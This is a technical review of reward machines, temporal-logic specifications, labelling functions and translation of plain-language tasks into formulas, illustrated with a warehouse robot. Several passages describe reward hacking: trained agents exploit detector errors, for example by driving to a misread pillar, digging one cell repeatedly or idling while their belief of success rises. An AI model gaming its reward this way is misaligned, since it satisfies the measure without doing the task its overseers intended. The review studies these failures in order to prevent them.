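Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine over a set P of atomic propositions as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ (they write F for T):

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the start state.
- T is a finite set of terminal states, where the machine stops. It is empty for tasks that never end.
- δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ T gives the next state from the current state and the current label. 2ᴾ is the set of all possible labels, meaning all subsets of P.
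- δᵣ: U × 2ᴾ → ℝ gives the reward for that step.

In the general version, the machine outputs a reward function at each step instead of a number, so a machine with one state can represent any Markov reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines machines with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that the agent cannot undo. Specifying the forbidden zone requires this distinction.

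| Current state | Condition | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound (start) | zone | Failed | 0 |
| Outbound | shelf ∧ ¬zone | Returning | 0 |
| Outbound | ¬shelf ∧ ¬zone | Outbound | 0 |
| Returning | zone | Failed | 0 |
| Returning | dock ∧ ¬zone | Done | 1 |
| Returning | ¬dock ∧ ¬zone | Returning | 0 |

The machine reads its first label after the robot's first move. In the passing run, it stays in "Outbound" at step 1, moves to "Returning" at step 2, stays there at step 3, and moves to "Done" at step 4 with a reward of 1. In the failing run, it moves from "Returning" to "Failed" at step 3 and gives no reward.

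The "¬zone" conditions prevent two rows from applying at once if a shelf stands inside the zone. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), which introduced reward machines, omits a condition of this kind. In its example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. According to the text, the agent receives a reward only if no decoration breaks, but in the diagram it receives a reward of 1 on reaching the office, whatever else is true. The omission makes no difference in the example, where each marked square carries one symbol, but it would matter if there were a decoration on the office square. The 2020 version adds the missing condition.

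### From formula to automaton

A program can produce a machine like this from a formula. One standard method keeps track of what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For the round trip, this is the whole formula at first:

1. F(shelf ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬zone. A step away from both the shelf and the zone leaves this unchanged.
2. F dock ∧ G ¬zone. This remains once the robot has reached the shelf.
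3. G ¬zone. This remains once the robot has returned to the dock.
4. False. This remains after any step in the zone, and nothing can repair it.

These four remainders become the states of a finite automaton. The third is its accepting state, because a run that ends there has satisfied the formula. Camacho and colleagues turn the automaton into a reward machine by attaching the formula's reward to every transition that ends in an accepting state. With several formulas, the machine has to track all their automata at once, so automata with 4, 5 and 6 states can produce a machine with 120 states.

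The handwritten machine stops at "Done" after delivery. The compiled machine has the same number of states, but it gives a reward of 1 again at every later step that avoids the zone, because the history still satisfies the formula. Camacho and colleagues met this problem in their coffee task and added a clause requiring that, after picking up the coffee, the agent be at the office only at the final step of the history. The formula is then true when the agent first arrives and false at every later step, so the agent gets the reward only once. The clause makes the formula harder to read, and a person who knew only the English task would not see why it was there.

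The versions also give different results for a robot that completes its round trip and then drives into the zone. The LTL formula rejects the run. The handwritten machine has already given its reward and stopped. SPECTRL rejects the finite log but accepts an endless run that begins this way, because it accepts any endless run with a finite beginning that satisfies the specification. The manager presumably wants the robot to stay out of the zone after deliveries as well, so the handwritten machine needs a "Done" state that keeps checking whether the robot enters the zone.

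The compiled automaton can also be very large. In the worst case, its number of states grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, although Camacho and colleagues report that existing tools work well in practice. Full LTL also needs a different kind of automaton, because it can require a robot to keep returning to the dock forever, which can't be confirmed from a finite log. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) compiles LTL formulas into limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Such an automaton accepts an endless run if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often.

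Reward machines can express some tasks that LTLf cannot. Suppose the robot must recharge on every second visit to the dock and may recharge or not on the other visits. A machine with two states can track whether the next visit is odd or even, but no LTLf formula can. Neither formalism can count without limit, so neither can require the robot to deliver exactly as many boxes as it collected if that number has no upper bound.

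Since so many languages compile to automata, Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a "lingua franca" for rewards. The languages they list include LTLf, regular expressions, and subsets of the programming language Golog and of TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. They also include a version of LTL that describes past events. In this version, the robot earns the warehouse reward when it is at the dock, has been at the shelf and has never been in the zone. This suits rewards well, since a reward at any step can depend only on what has already happened. Because all these languages can be translated into reward machines, researchers need only one learning algorithm for them, and designers can combine rewards written in different languages. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) also cites work that translates plain language into reward machines.

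An automaton compiled from temporal logic is more useful to the learning algorithm than to a human reader. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) object in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that this compilation typically produces large automata that can obscure the original task. People can still review the formula, but only if they trust the compiler and know when the resulting machine gives reward.

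### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to measured quantities and puts time limits on its operators, whereas LTL has no time limits and treats each proposition as true or false. STL's basic statements are inequalities such as "distance to the shelf < 0.5 m". F[0,20] φ means that φ is true at some point in the next 20 seconds, and G[0,50] φ means that φ stays true for the next 50 seconds.

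STL can also calculate how strongly a run satisfies a formula. This number, the robustness value, is positive if the run passes and negative if it fails. The rules are:

- For y > b the value is y − b, and for y < b it is b − y.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- F takes the largest value in its time window, and G takes the smallest.
- For φ U ψ, take each moment in the window and find the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value up to then. The result is the largest of these numbers.

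Let s be the robot's distance to the shelf, d its distance to the dock, and z its distance from the zone, all in metres, with z negative inside the zone. The manager now wants the robot to reach the shelf within 20 seconds, return to the dock within 30 seconds of reaching it, and stay out of the zone for the full 50:

F[0,20](s < 0.5 ∧ F[0,30](d < 0.5)) ∧ G[0,50](z > 0).

Suppose a run produces these readings.

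| Seconds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| d | 0.1 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| z | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

At each moment, the value of the return to the dock is the largest value of 0.5 − d over the following 30 seconds. This is 0.4 at second 0 (when the robot is still at the dock), −0.4 at second 10 and 0.4 at second 20. The values of 0.5 − s at the same moments are −11.5, −5.5 and 0.3. "And" takes the smaller number of each pair, which is the 0.5 − s value every time, and the outer F takes the largest of these, 0.3. The value of the zone part is the smallest value of z, 0.6. The robustness value is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.6, which is 0.3.

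The run therefore passes with a margin of 0.3 metres, so it would still pass if every reading were wrong by slightly less than that. If the robot had been 0.4 metres inside the zone at second 30, the value would have been −0.4.

It is easy to make a mistake even when writing the rules down. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) has "max" instead of "min" in the rule for "and". With "max", the trespassing run would score 0.4 and pass.

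A robustness value gives only the tightest margin, so 0.3 does not show whether the robot nearly missed the shelf or nearly entered the zone. If one inequality is in metres and another in kilograms, "and" compares the two numbers as if they were in the same unit. A designer has to choose a scale for each quantity, which brings back some of the weighting problem that logic was supposed to remove. A robustness value computed from readings taken every 10 seconds also cannot show what the robot did between readings.

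### Common slips

Some formulas look right but accept the wrong runs. In the table, A and B are any two places, and "delivered" is a proposition that becomes true at delivery.

| Intended task | Faulty formula | A run it wrongly accepts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the shelf, then return to the dock | F shelf ∧ F dock | The robot starts at the dock, drives to the shelf and stays there | F(shelf ∧ F dock) |
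| Visit A and, at a later step, B | F(A ∧ F B) | The robot makes one stop where A and B overlap | F(A ∧ X F B) |
| Visit A before any visit to B | F(A ∧ F B) | The robot visits B, then A, then B again | (¬B U A) ∧ F(A ∧ X F B) |
| Never enter the zone | ¬zone U delivered | The robot enters the zone after delivery | G ¬zone |
| Scan at the shelf at some point | F(shelf → scan) | The robot never goes near the shelf | F(shelf ∧ scan) |

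The last formula fails because "if at the shelf, then scan" is true at any step away from the shelf.

Published tasks differ in how strictly they enforce order. *PlatoLTL* (2026) writes long sequences of visits with "X F", so each visit must come at a later step than the previous one. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) describe a car that must reach point A first and then point B, and write this as F(A ∧ F B), with an added safety condition. A car that passes through B on its way to A still satisfies this formula if it later returns to B. That is a mistake only if "first" means that the car must avoid B until it reaches A. This stricter rule would not suit the warehouse task, because ¬dock U shelf is false for every run that starts at the dock.

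Numerical thresholds can also be written incorrectly. Bozkurt and colleagues require a robot to return to the central region between −2 and 2 after visiting either of two targets. As printed, their two conditions are x − 2 ≥ 0 and −(x + 2) ≥ 0, which no position can meet because x would have to be at least 2 and at most −2. Since the task also requires the robot to visit the targets, no run can satisfy the printed specification. The correct conditions are x + 2 ≥ 0 and 2 − x ≥ 0.

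Sometimes a correct formula has an inaccurate plain-language description. For a simulated car, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues write F[0,85] G[0,15](speed > 25) and describe it as "always accelerates eventually". A car that holds a steady speed of 26 satisfies the formula without accelerating. A manager who approved the description would be approving a different task from the one the computer checks.

### Extensions for objects, measurements and time

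Ordinary LTL hides the meaning of each proposition in the labelling code. Olivieri and colleagues move that meaning into the formula by using a first-order temporal logic, LTLfMT, in which a proposition can be a statement about numbers, identifiers or database records. Picking up the right box becomes

(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10.

The robot must be within a distance r of the box's position (xₒ, yₒ), and the box must have the right identifier and weigh less than 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates this formula at each step, so a designer can specify a new task by writing a new formula instead of programming another detector. The reader can see exactly what "at the box" means, but has to work through geometry instead of reading a single word.

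The full logic is also undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every formula whether any run could satisfy it. To avoid this, Olivieri and colleagues remove the operators that compare a variable's value with its value at the next step. A designer then cannot directly write "the load never gets lighter from one step to the next" and has to add the previous weight to the state. Even with this restriction, some kinds of data and some uses of "for all" and "there exists" can make formulas undecidable.

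"For all" is useful in a warehouse with many objects. Suppose a robot has to visit all eight pallets marked "fragile" in any order. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for each set of pallets visited so far, 256 in total. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) allows a single transition with the condition "all fragile pallets visited". Its machine keeps a list of everything the agent has observed since entering the current state, and the condition becomes true when every fragile pallet is on the list. The diagram is much shorter, but the reader has to know that "all" means "all at some point since the agent entered the current state", not "all at once". The list, rather than the diagram, now records which pallets have been visited, so the state's name alone no longer shows which ones remain.

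*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) also does without a labelling function. Its transitions use linear inequalities on the raw state, such as 4 ≤ x ≤ 5 ∧ 2 ≤ y ≤ 3 in place of "shelf". The inequalities on the transitions out of each machine state must cover every possible input, and two that lead to different machine states must never be true together. A solver can check both conditions automatically, which would have caught the overlapping "shelf" and "zone" rows. However, the reader needs a floor plan to tell that the inequalities describe the shelf.

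Two other proposals from 2026 add STL's measurements and time limits to reward machines. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues let a designer use STL formulas as the conditions on a machine's transitions. One of their tasks asks a cart with an upright pole to visit a region on the left and then one on the right. A second machine ends the run if

F[100,200] G[0,300](x < 0)

is true, meaning that the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting somewhere between steps 100 and 200. An ordinary reward machine would need hundreds of states to count that far. The short formula is easier to read, but a person has to understand two languages, and has to know how the machine deals with a future it has not yet seen. During a run, the software calculates lower and upper limits for the robustness value, and a transition can depend on either limit passing a threshold.

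Bozkurt and colleagues instead compile a complete STL formula into a reward machine. They use a timed automaton, which has a clock as well as states, and start another copy whenever the formula requires timing a new event. In one example, a robot must eventually reach a target region and then return within one time unit whenever it leaves. After only four observations, the machine's memory holds three copies, each with a clock reading and five probabilities, or 18 numbers in total. The probabilities allow for small measurement errors, so a measured position near the region's edge counts as partly inside and partly outside.

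This covers all of STL, including nested deadlines, without storing the entire history. Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the list of copies can grow without limit, so they cap it and treat anything that doesn't fit as a failure. A person can still read the formula, but would learn little about the robot's progress from the machine's memory.

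## Tying the words of the specification to what the agent senses

So far, every trace has listed "dock", "shelf" and "zone" without error. A real robot senses wheel turns, distances and camera images. A program has to work out from these whether the robot is at the shelf, and its errors limit how exact a formula can be.

### The labelling function

Toro Icarte and colleagues define the labelling function as

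L: S × A × S → 2ᴾ,

which takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the set of atomic propositions that are true. In a grid world, L can look up the agent's square. In the warehouse, it might return "shelf" when the robot's coordinates are within half a metre of the shelf's. If the robot has only a camera, L has to classify images, and if the agent works with documents, L has to interpret text.

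Most theory takes L as given. Toro Icarte and colleagues include it in the problem definition, so their results hold whether or not its labels are correct. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes L as a set of event detectors that trigger when a proposition is true. According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), much of the literature assumes that the agent can observe the propositions, either perfectly or with some noise. Olivieri and colleagues object that treating L as a black box can lead to errors and makes the formulas built on it harder to interpret.

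Labels can be wrong even when the program has access to the exact state of the world. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success checkers of three simulated robot benchmarks. These checkers read positions directly from the simulator. For each of 142 tasks, a language model compared the instruction with the checker's code, proposed up to four situations where the two might not match, and staged them in the simulator. A second model then judged images of these situations without seeing the code. The audit confirmed 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 of these defects the checker accepted unfinished work, and in the other 21 it rejected finished work.

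In one task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The checker tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the software has commanded both grippers to open. It accepted a run in which a gripper was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. "Eventually on the stand" would be a good formula for this task, but the code that checks "on the stand" is wrong. When Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored the same runs, the verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a policy's runs.

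### What a 1% error does to a formula

Suppose the "shelf" detector never misses the shelf but wrongly reports it in 1% of all other steps, independently each time. A robot that never goes near the shelf has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of getting through 200 steps without a false report. "Eventually shelf" is therefore wrongly judged satisfied in about 87% of such runs. To bring that below 5%, the detector's false-report rate would have to be below about one in 3,900 steps.

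For "always not zone", detector errors produce false violations instead. If the "zone" detector has the same error rate, a robot that never enters the zone is still marked as violating the clause in 87% of its runs.

Together, the two errors make good and useless behaviour almost indistinguishable. The table gives the probability that a 200-step run passes each part of the round-trip formula, F(shelf ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬zone, assuming the "dock" detector is perfect.

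| Robot | Visits in order | Never in the zone | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the trip and avoids the zone | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Stays at the dock for the whole run | 87% | 13% | 12% |

A learner would need a great many runs to notice that making the trip is worth anything.

Most events in a specification are rare, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the events it reports. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of a grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. Out of 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, the 200 from coffee squares produce 198 correct reports of coffee, and the other 10,600 produce 106 false ones. Only 198 of the 304 reports, about 65%, are therefore correct.

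Requiring two reports in a row cuts the chance of a false "eventually shelf" from 87% to about 2%, if errors are independent. Song and colleagues use a similar rule in their repaired checkers, which count a success only after the conditions have held for one second. But real detectors tend to repeat their errors. A detector that labels a pillar as a shelf in one frame will probably do so again in the next.

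### Why training finds the errors

Suppose the 1% error rate comes entirely from one square in a hundred, where a pillar looks like the shelf. A robot that wanders evenly over the floor gets a false report in 1% of its steps. A robot in training earns reward for each false report, so it learns to drive to the pillar, where the detector is wrong every time. The measured error rate was correct for the wandering robot, but training has changed which states the robot visits. Similarly, if a shortcut runs through a blind spot in the "zone" detector, the robot can save time by taking it without the detector registering a violation.

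Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of failure in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, using a simulated robot that handles boxes and drawers. They trained a network on labelled examples to predict the rewards for whole tasks, then trained policies on its predictions. The policies earned high reward according to the network but almost none according to the true labels. General-purpose models that judge images make similar mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the highest score to a run that ended with a toy monkey still in the air above a towel.

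Wrong labels can also mislead an agent whose rewards are correct. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a simulated car has to fetch a package without running a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so the car cannot see the light when it reverses into the crossing. An agent that treated its detector's best guess as fact often reversed through the red light to save time. The training rewards came from the true labels, so the detector's mistakes did not change the rewards directly and only corrupted the agent's record of what it had done.

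### Keeping track of progress under doubt

An agent with an unreliable labelling function can't be sure which state its reward machine is in. Li and colleagues (2024) compare three ways of estimating that state.

The simplest approach is to run the machine on the detector's best guesses. If the detector wrongly reports "shelf" even once, the machine moves to "Returning", and nothing later corrects the mistake.

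Another method keeps a probability for each machine state and updates all of them at every step. If b is the current belief that an event has happened and p is the probability that it is happening now, the new belief is b + (1 − b)p. After k identical readings this gives 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula behind the 87%, so the method makes the same assumption of independence. Li and colleagues give the example of a mining robot that cannot tell gold from worthless pyrite and gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold. Its belief that it has found gold is 51% after digging there twice and 97% after ten times, although digging the same cell again reveals nothing new. Trained agents exploited this by digging in one cell repeatedly. In another task, an agent that had to clean a kitchen often stayed in the hallway while its belief that the kitchen was already clean kept rising.

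The third method trains a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, to predict the reward machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of one cell count only once. In all four test environments, the method did about as well as an agent with perfect labels, while a recurrent network trained without the reward machine made little progress. But in the three larger environments, the method needed 2,000 training episodes labelled with the machine's true states. Each network also works for only one reward machine, so a designer who changes the task has to train a new one.

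*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* addresses the harder problem of learning the reward machine itself from uncertain labels. Its method, Prob-IRM, draws ten possible clean traces from each noisy run, according to the label probabilities. It then searches for a small machine that explains as many of the more likely traces as possible. The method still needs a person or system that can judge with certainty whether each run ended in success, failure or neither.

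The experiments used sensors with 100%, 90% and 80% "confidence", meaning the probability that a sensor's report is correct. On the coffee grid above, a sensor must be right on about 99.5% of steps to reach 80% confidence. Prob-IRM solved two delivery tasks at all three levels, roughly matching an agent with a correct handwritten machine. A method that ignored the noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. At 80% confidence, Prob-IRM could learn to visit up to three places in order, but its performance began to drop with four and was very poor with five, because runs without a labelling error become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows.

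When several sensors were noisy at once, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. The handwritten machine moved straight from start to success if the sensors reported coffee and the office together, so the estimated probability of having reached success rose gradually at every step. The learned machine slowed this rise. The machine that works best with a noisy sensor may differ from the one that describes the task most plainly, and a reader can't tell which parts of the better-performing machine describe the task and which compensate for the sensor.

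Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can label images without a detector trained for each word. Li and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the traffic-light task almost as well as a purpose-built classifier. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) combines a vision-language model with a reward machine. It estimates how often the vision-language model misses each proposition and how often it falsely reports one, then uses these rates to update the belief. It also builds physical constraints into the reward machine. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of "drawer open" cannot complete the task early. The method succeeded more often than earlier vision-language rewards in a grid world, a robot-arm task and a 3D collecting task. It still needs some true labels to estimate the error rates, and those rates may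 no longer hold once training has led the agent to new states.

### Learning what the words refer to

Li and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages rely on handwritten labelling functions that read the simulator. Their method, Ground-Compose-Reinforce, instead learns the labelling function from a fixed set of example trajectories in which every state is labelled. It trains a classifier for the individual words and feeds the classifier's output to any reward machine that uses those words. The agent computes its own rewards this way and never sees the true ones. The method also estimates how close each word is to becoming true or false, and uses these estimates to guide the agent.

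In an image-based grid world, the example trajectories came from random movement. In the drawer environment, a person steered the robot and handled no more than one box per trajectory. The table shows average scores over five training runs, measured against the true labels.

| Task | Best example in the data | Ground-Compose-Reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 |
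| Visit all six objects in a required colour order | 1 | 0.94 |
| Visit three colours in order and avoid triangles | 1 | 1.00 |
| Hold up the red box for as long as possible (steps) | 736 | 1,538 |
| Reveal the green box if it is in a closed drawer, then lift it | 1 | 0.61 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, a task that was not in the examples. Methods that learned whole tasks instead of single words scored 0.05 or less on every task. This is good evidence for learning words separately and combining them with the formal language. It is weaker evidence that labels are easy to obtain, because the labels in the data came from a handwritten labelling function. The agent also failed to reveal and lift the green box in about four out of ten runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity in the propositions remains a concern, even if the language that combines them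 is exact.

Other methods don't need labels for individual states. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train the labelling function from raw observations and occasional rewards, together with a policy for many LTL tasks. Their agent performs about as well as one given the true labels. *Time to Reason* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model sees sequences of images and is told only whether each whole sequence complies with a formula.

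Such training tests words only through their effect on the outcome. In the earlier game task, the agent had to collect wood and iron in any order and then use the factory. A classifier that called wood "iron" and iron "wood" would still judge every attempt correctly, and the mistake would appear only when someone asked for wood alone. Good performance on one formula therefore does not show that its words mean what a reader thinks, though training on many formulas that use the words differently should catch most such swaps.

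### Sensor terms or human terms

Propositions close to human concepts are easier to read than propositions close to the sensors, but harder to check. A designer can move the difficulty between the formula and the labelling function, but can't remove it.

| What "shelf" means | Checking it | Reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ≤ x ≤ 5 and 2 ≤ y ≤ 3 | Compare two measurements with fixed limits | The reader needs a floor plan |
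| A switch on the shelf is pressed | Read one signal | The reader has to know what else could press the switch |
| An image classifier reports a shelf | Test it on labelled images, and again when the lighting or the policy changes | The word is familiar, but the training images determine its limits |
| A vision-language model answers yes to "Is the robot at the shelf?" | Test it in the same way, and again when the question or the model changes | Anyone can read the question, but not predict every answer |

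A designer can choose a different method for each proposition. Coordinates suit "zone", because a missed violation could injure someone and an inspector can recompute the label from a log. They don't help much with "the box is damaged", which probably needs a classifier with a known error rate.

Even using coordinates can involve a hidden choice about which part of the robot to track. If x and y give the centre of the robot's base, an arm that swings into the zone does not count as entering it, and the warehouse manager would have to read the labelling code to find that out.

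## Drafting a specification from plain language or from demonstrations

The warehouse manager can write "Go to the shelf, come back to the dock, and stay out of the forbidden zone", but probably not the equivalent logical formula, F(shelf ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬zone. A language model can draft the formula from the sentence, or a program can infer one from example runs, but someone still has to check whether the draft is right.

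### From a sentence to a formula

Translation into LTL usually involves these steps:

1. Extract the propositions. The manager's sentence contains "shelf", "dock" and "zone".
2. Compose the operators. The translator has to work out that the dock visit comes after the shelf visit, and that "stay out" applies to the whole run.
3. Check the syntax. A parser confirms that the output is a well-formed formula. A solver can also confirm that some runs satisfy it and some do not.
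4. Test equivalence with a reference formula. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if they accept exactly the same runs. A solver searches for a run that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ¬φ ∧ ψ, and if there is none, the translation is correct.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness by this last test. The test can be used only in experiments, since a manager who had a reference formula would not need a translation. It also fails when two formulas use different names for the same thing, such as "shelf" and "at_shelf". For that reason, *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to judge any output that does not match the reference exactly.

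Syntax is the easiest part to guarantee. Schön and colleagues have a small classifier answer fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, and a program assembles the answers into a formula, so every output is well-formed. On a benchmark about a mining rover, the most accurate language model fine-tuned on the same data made 3.6 times as many errors as their translators. But a fixed list of questions can't produce a formula that its designer did not anticipate, so sentences with deeper nesting need a second version of the method that builds the formula one level at a time.

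Well-formed translations into temporal logic are often wrong. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator on requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. About 86% of its outputs were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. Of the wrong outputs, 72% passed every automatic check. They examined 100 of these by hand and found that the most common error was wrong grouping, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r).

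### How accurate the translations are

Three other groups tested general-purpose models, with and without extra help. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses models small enough to run locally. The tool adds similar solved examples to the prompt, restricts the output to valid LTL and returns parser errors to the model. For *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. Their tool, Req2LTL, uses a model to break each requirement into a tree, which fixed rules turn into LTL. For *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models two worked examples and 15 requirements from real software documents. They ran each model five times on each requirement, which produced 450 formulas.

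| Study | How it scored correctness | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Andresel and colleagues, 70 requirements | Logical equivalence to the expected formula | Qwen2.5-14B: 69% alone, 79% with the tool; Mistral-7B: 7% alone, 40% with the tool |
| Ma and colleagues, 112 aerospace requirements | Two experts had to agree that the formula matched the reference | GPT-4o: 44% alone, 88% with the tool; DeepSeek-V3: 35% alone, 87% with the tool |
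| Newcomb and Ochoa, 15 requirements | Manual judgement of meaning, averaged over single attempts | GPT 5.2: 83%; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 81%; Claude Opus 4.5: 75%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 73%; Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B: 69%; GPT 5-mini: 63% |
| Quansah and Bonnah, test set from thirteen fields | Automatic equivalence check | Their own model: 28%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 15%; GPT-4o: 15% |

The rows are not comparable because the requirements and the scoring differ. The aerospace set leaves out requirements with explicit time limits, which LTL cannot express. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current scores are probably higher.

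In the aerospace study, GPT-4o without the tool could identify the parts of a requirement but often could not combine them correctly. It found 98.5% of the propositions but produced only 49 correct formulas out of 112. Sentence length probably matters too. Req2LTL scored about 95% on academic benchmarks, where sentences average 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), while sentences in the aerospace set average 44.

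Even short requirements can be hard to formalize. One requirement from Newcomb and Ochoa allows an operator to override an automatic mode except under two special conditions, and only 17% of attempts to write it as a formula were correct. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition holds but didn't prohibit it otherwise, so it also accepted runs in which the override is permitted while one of the conditions holds.

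### Mistranslations and disputed references

One of the aerospace requirements says that in a certain navigation mode, the output "will be set" to one of four calculations. Writing "valid" for the mode and "output" for any of the four, GPT-4o's translation is G(valid → output), while the reference is G(valid → F output). The two disagree about a computer that needs two steps to choose a calculation:

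| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | false | true | true | true | true |
| output | false | false | false | true | true |
| valid → output | true | false | false | true | true |
| valid → F output | true | true | true | true | true |

GPT-4o's formula requires the output to be set immediately, so it rejects this run. The reference formula accepts the run, but it would also accept one in which the computer took an hour to set the output.

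A second requirement says that while two navigation modules are in use, the angle must be a weighted average of their readings, "unless" the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The two formulas are:

- GPT-4o: G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)
- Reference: G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

Ma and colleagues count the first formula as an error because it translates "unless" as "and not" instead of "until". But the reference is also questionable, because "until" in LTL requires the ending condition to happen eventually. The reference therefore rejects a flight on which both modules work throughout and GPS never returns, even if the average is correct at every step. Nothing in the English sentence requires GPS to return, so GPT-4o's formula is arguably closer to it here. Two annotators had translated each requirement independently, and a senior engineer had reviewed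 the results. An accuracy score measures agreement with the reference, which experts can also get wrong.

A plain-language requirement often has no single correct formula. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean in the same step, in the next step or at some later time. On a set of 36 difficult sentences, their tool scored 50% when only the expert's reading counted and 64% when other plausible readings did too. It scored 75% on the stricter measure when its library of solved examples included sentences with the same structure as some of the test sentences. The library can also determine which reading the model produces. For "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the tool's formula applied either when a and b were not both true or only when both were false, depending on whether the library contained a near-copy of the sentence. An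 organisation could add examples that follow its own conventions, but one wrong example could cause the same mistake in many formulas.

### Correcting a draft

nl2spec, an interactive tool from 2023, lets a person correct part of a translation. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, the model lists which fragment of the sentence produced which fragment of the formula. If the manager's draft paired "Go to the shelf, come back to the dock" with F shelf ∧ F dock, an engineer could correct that entry and have the model rebuild the whole formula.

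Such corrections made a large difference with older models. Andresel and colleagues report that on the same 36 difficult sentences, nl2spec's accuracy rose from 44% to 86% with OpenAI's Codex and from 33% to 58% with GPT-3.5 after users corrected its drafts. A list of fragments is less helpful when every fragment is right but the grouping is wrong, which was the most common error in Quansah and Bonnah's sample. Req2LTL displays the whole tree instead. Within ten minutes, experts using this display corrected all 13 wrong formulas in its automatic translations of the aerospace requirements.

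A solver can also find some errors by checking whether several formulas contradict one another. Andresel and colleagues gave their tool three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model mistranslated the second as "there are never any requests", which contradicts the third, and the solver flagged the conflict. But these requirements contradict one another even when translated correctly, so an engineer has to read the explanation to tell whether the fault is in the translation or the original sentences.

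### Generated reward code

Language models can also write the reward function directly. Eureka, a 2023 system, made this approach well known. It gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, then trained a policy on each reward function GPT-4 wrote. It kept the best reward function and sent training statistics back to GPT-4 for another round. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The main drawback, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes, is that each round requires many full training runs.

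Those runs are necessary because code can run without errors and still fail as a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. All eight generated rewards passed the code checks, but the success rates of the policies they produced ranged from 0% to 89%.

Eureka picks the best reward using the benchmark's score, so someone has already specified the task, and the generated code mainly provides the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. A later method, RDA, replaces the benchmark score with a vision-language model that rates from images how far a task has been completed. This is closer to the manager's situation, but some tasks are hard to judge by eye. Human ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for Meta-World's robot-arm tasks but only 0.26 for HumanoidBench's simulated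 humanoids. A model's ratings of the same images will probably also be less reliable for the humanoids.

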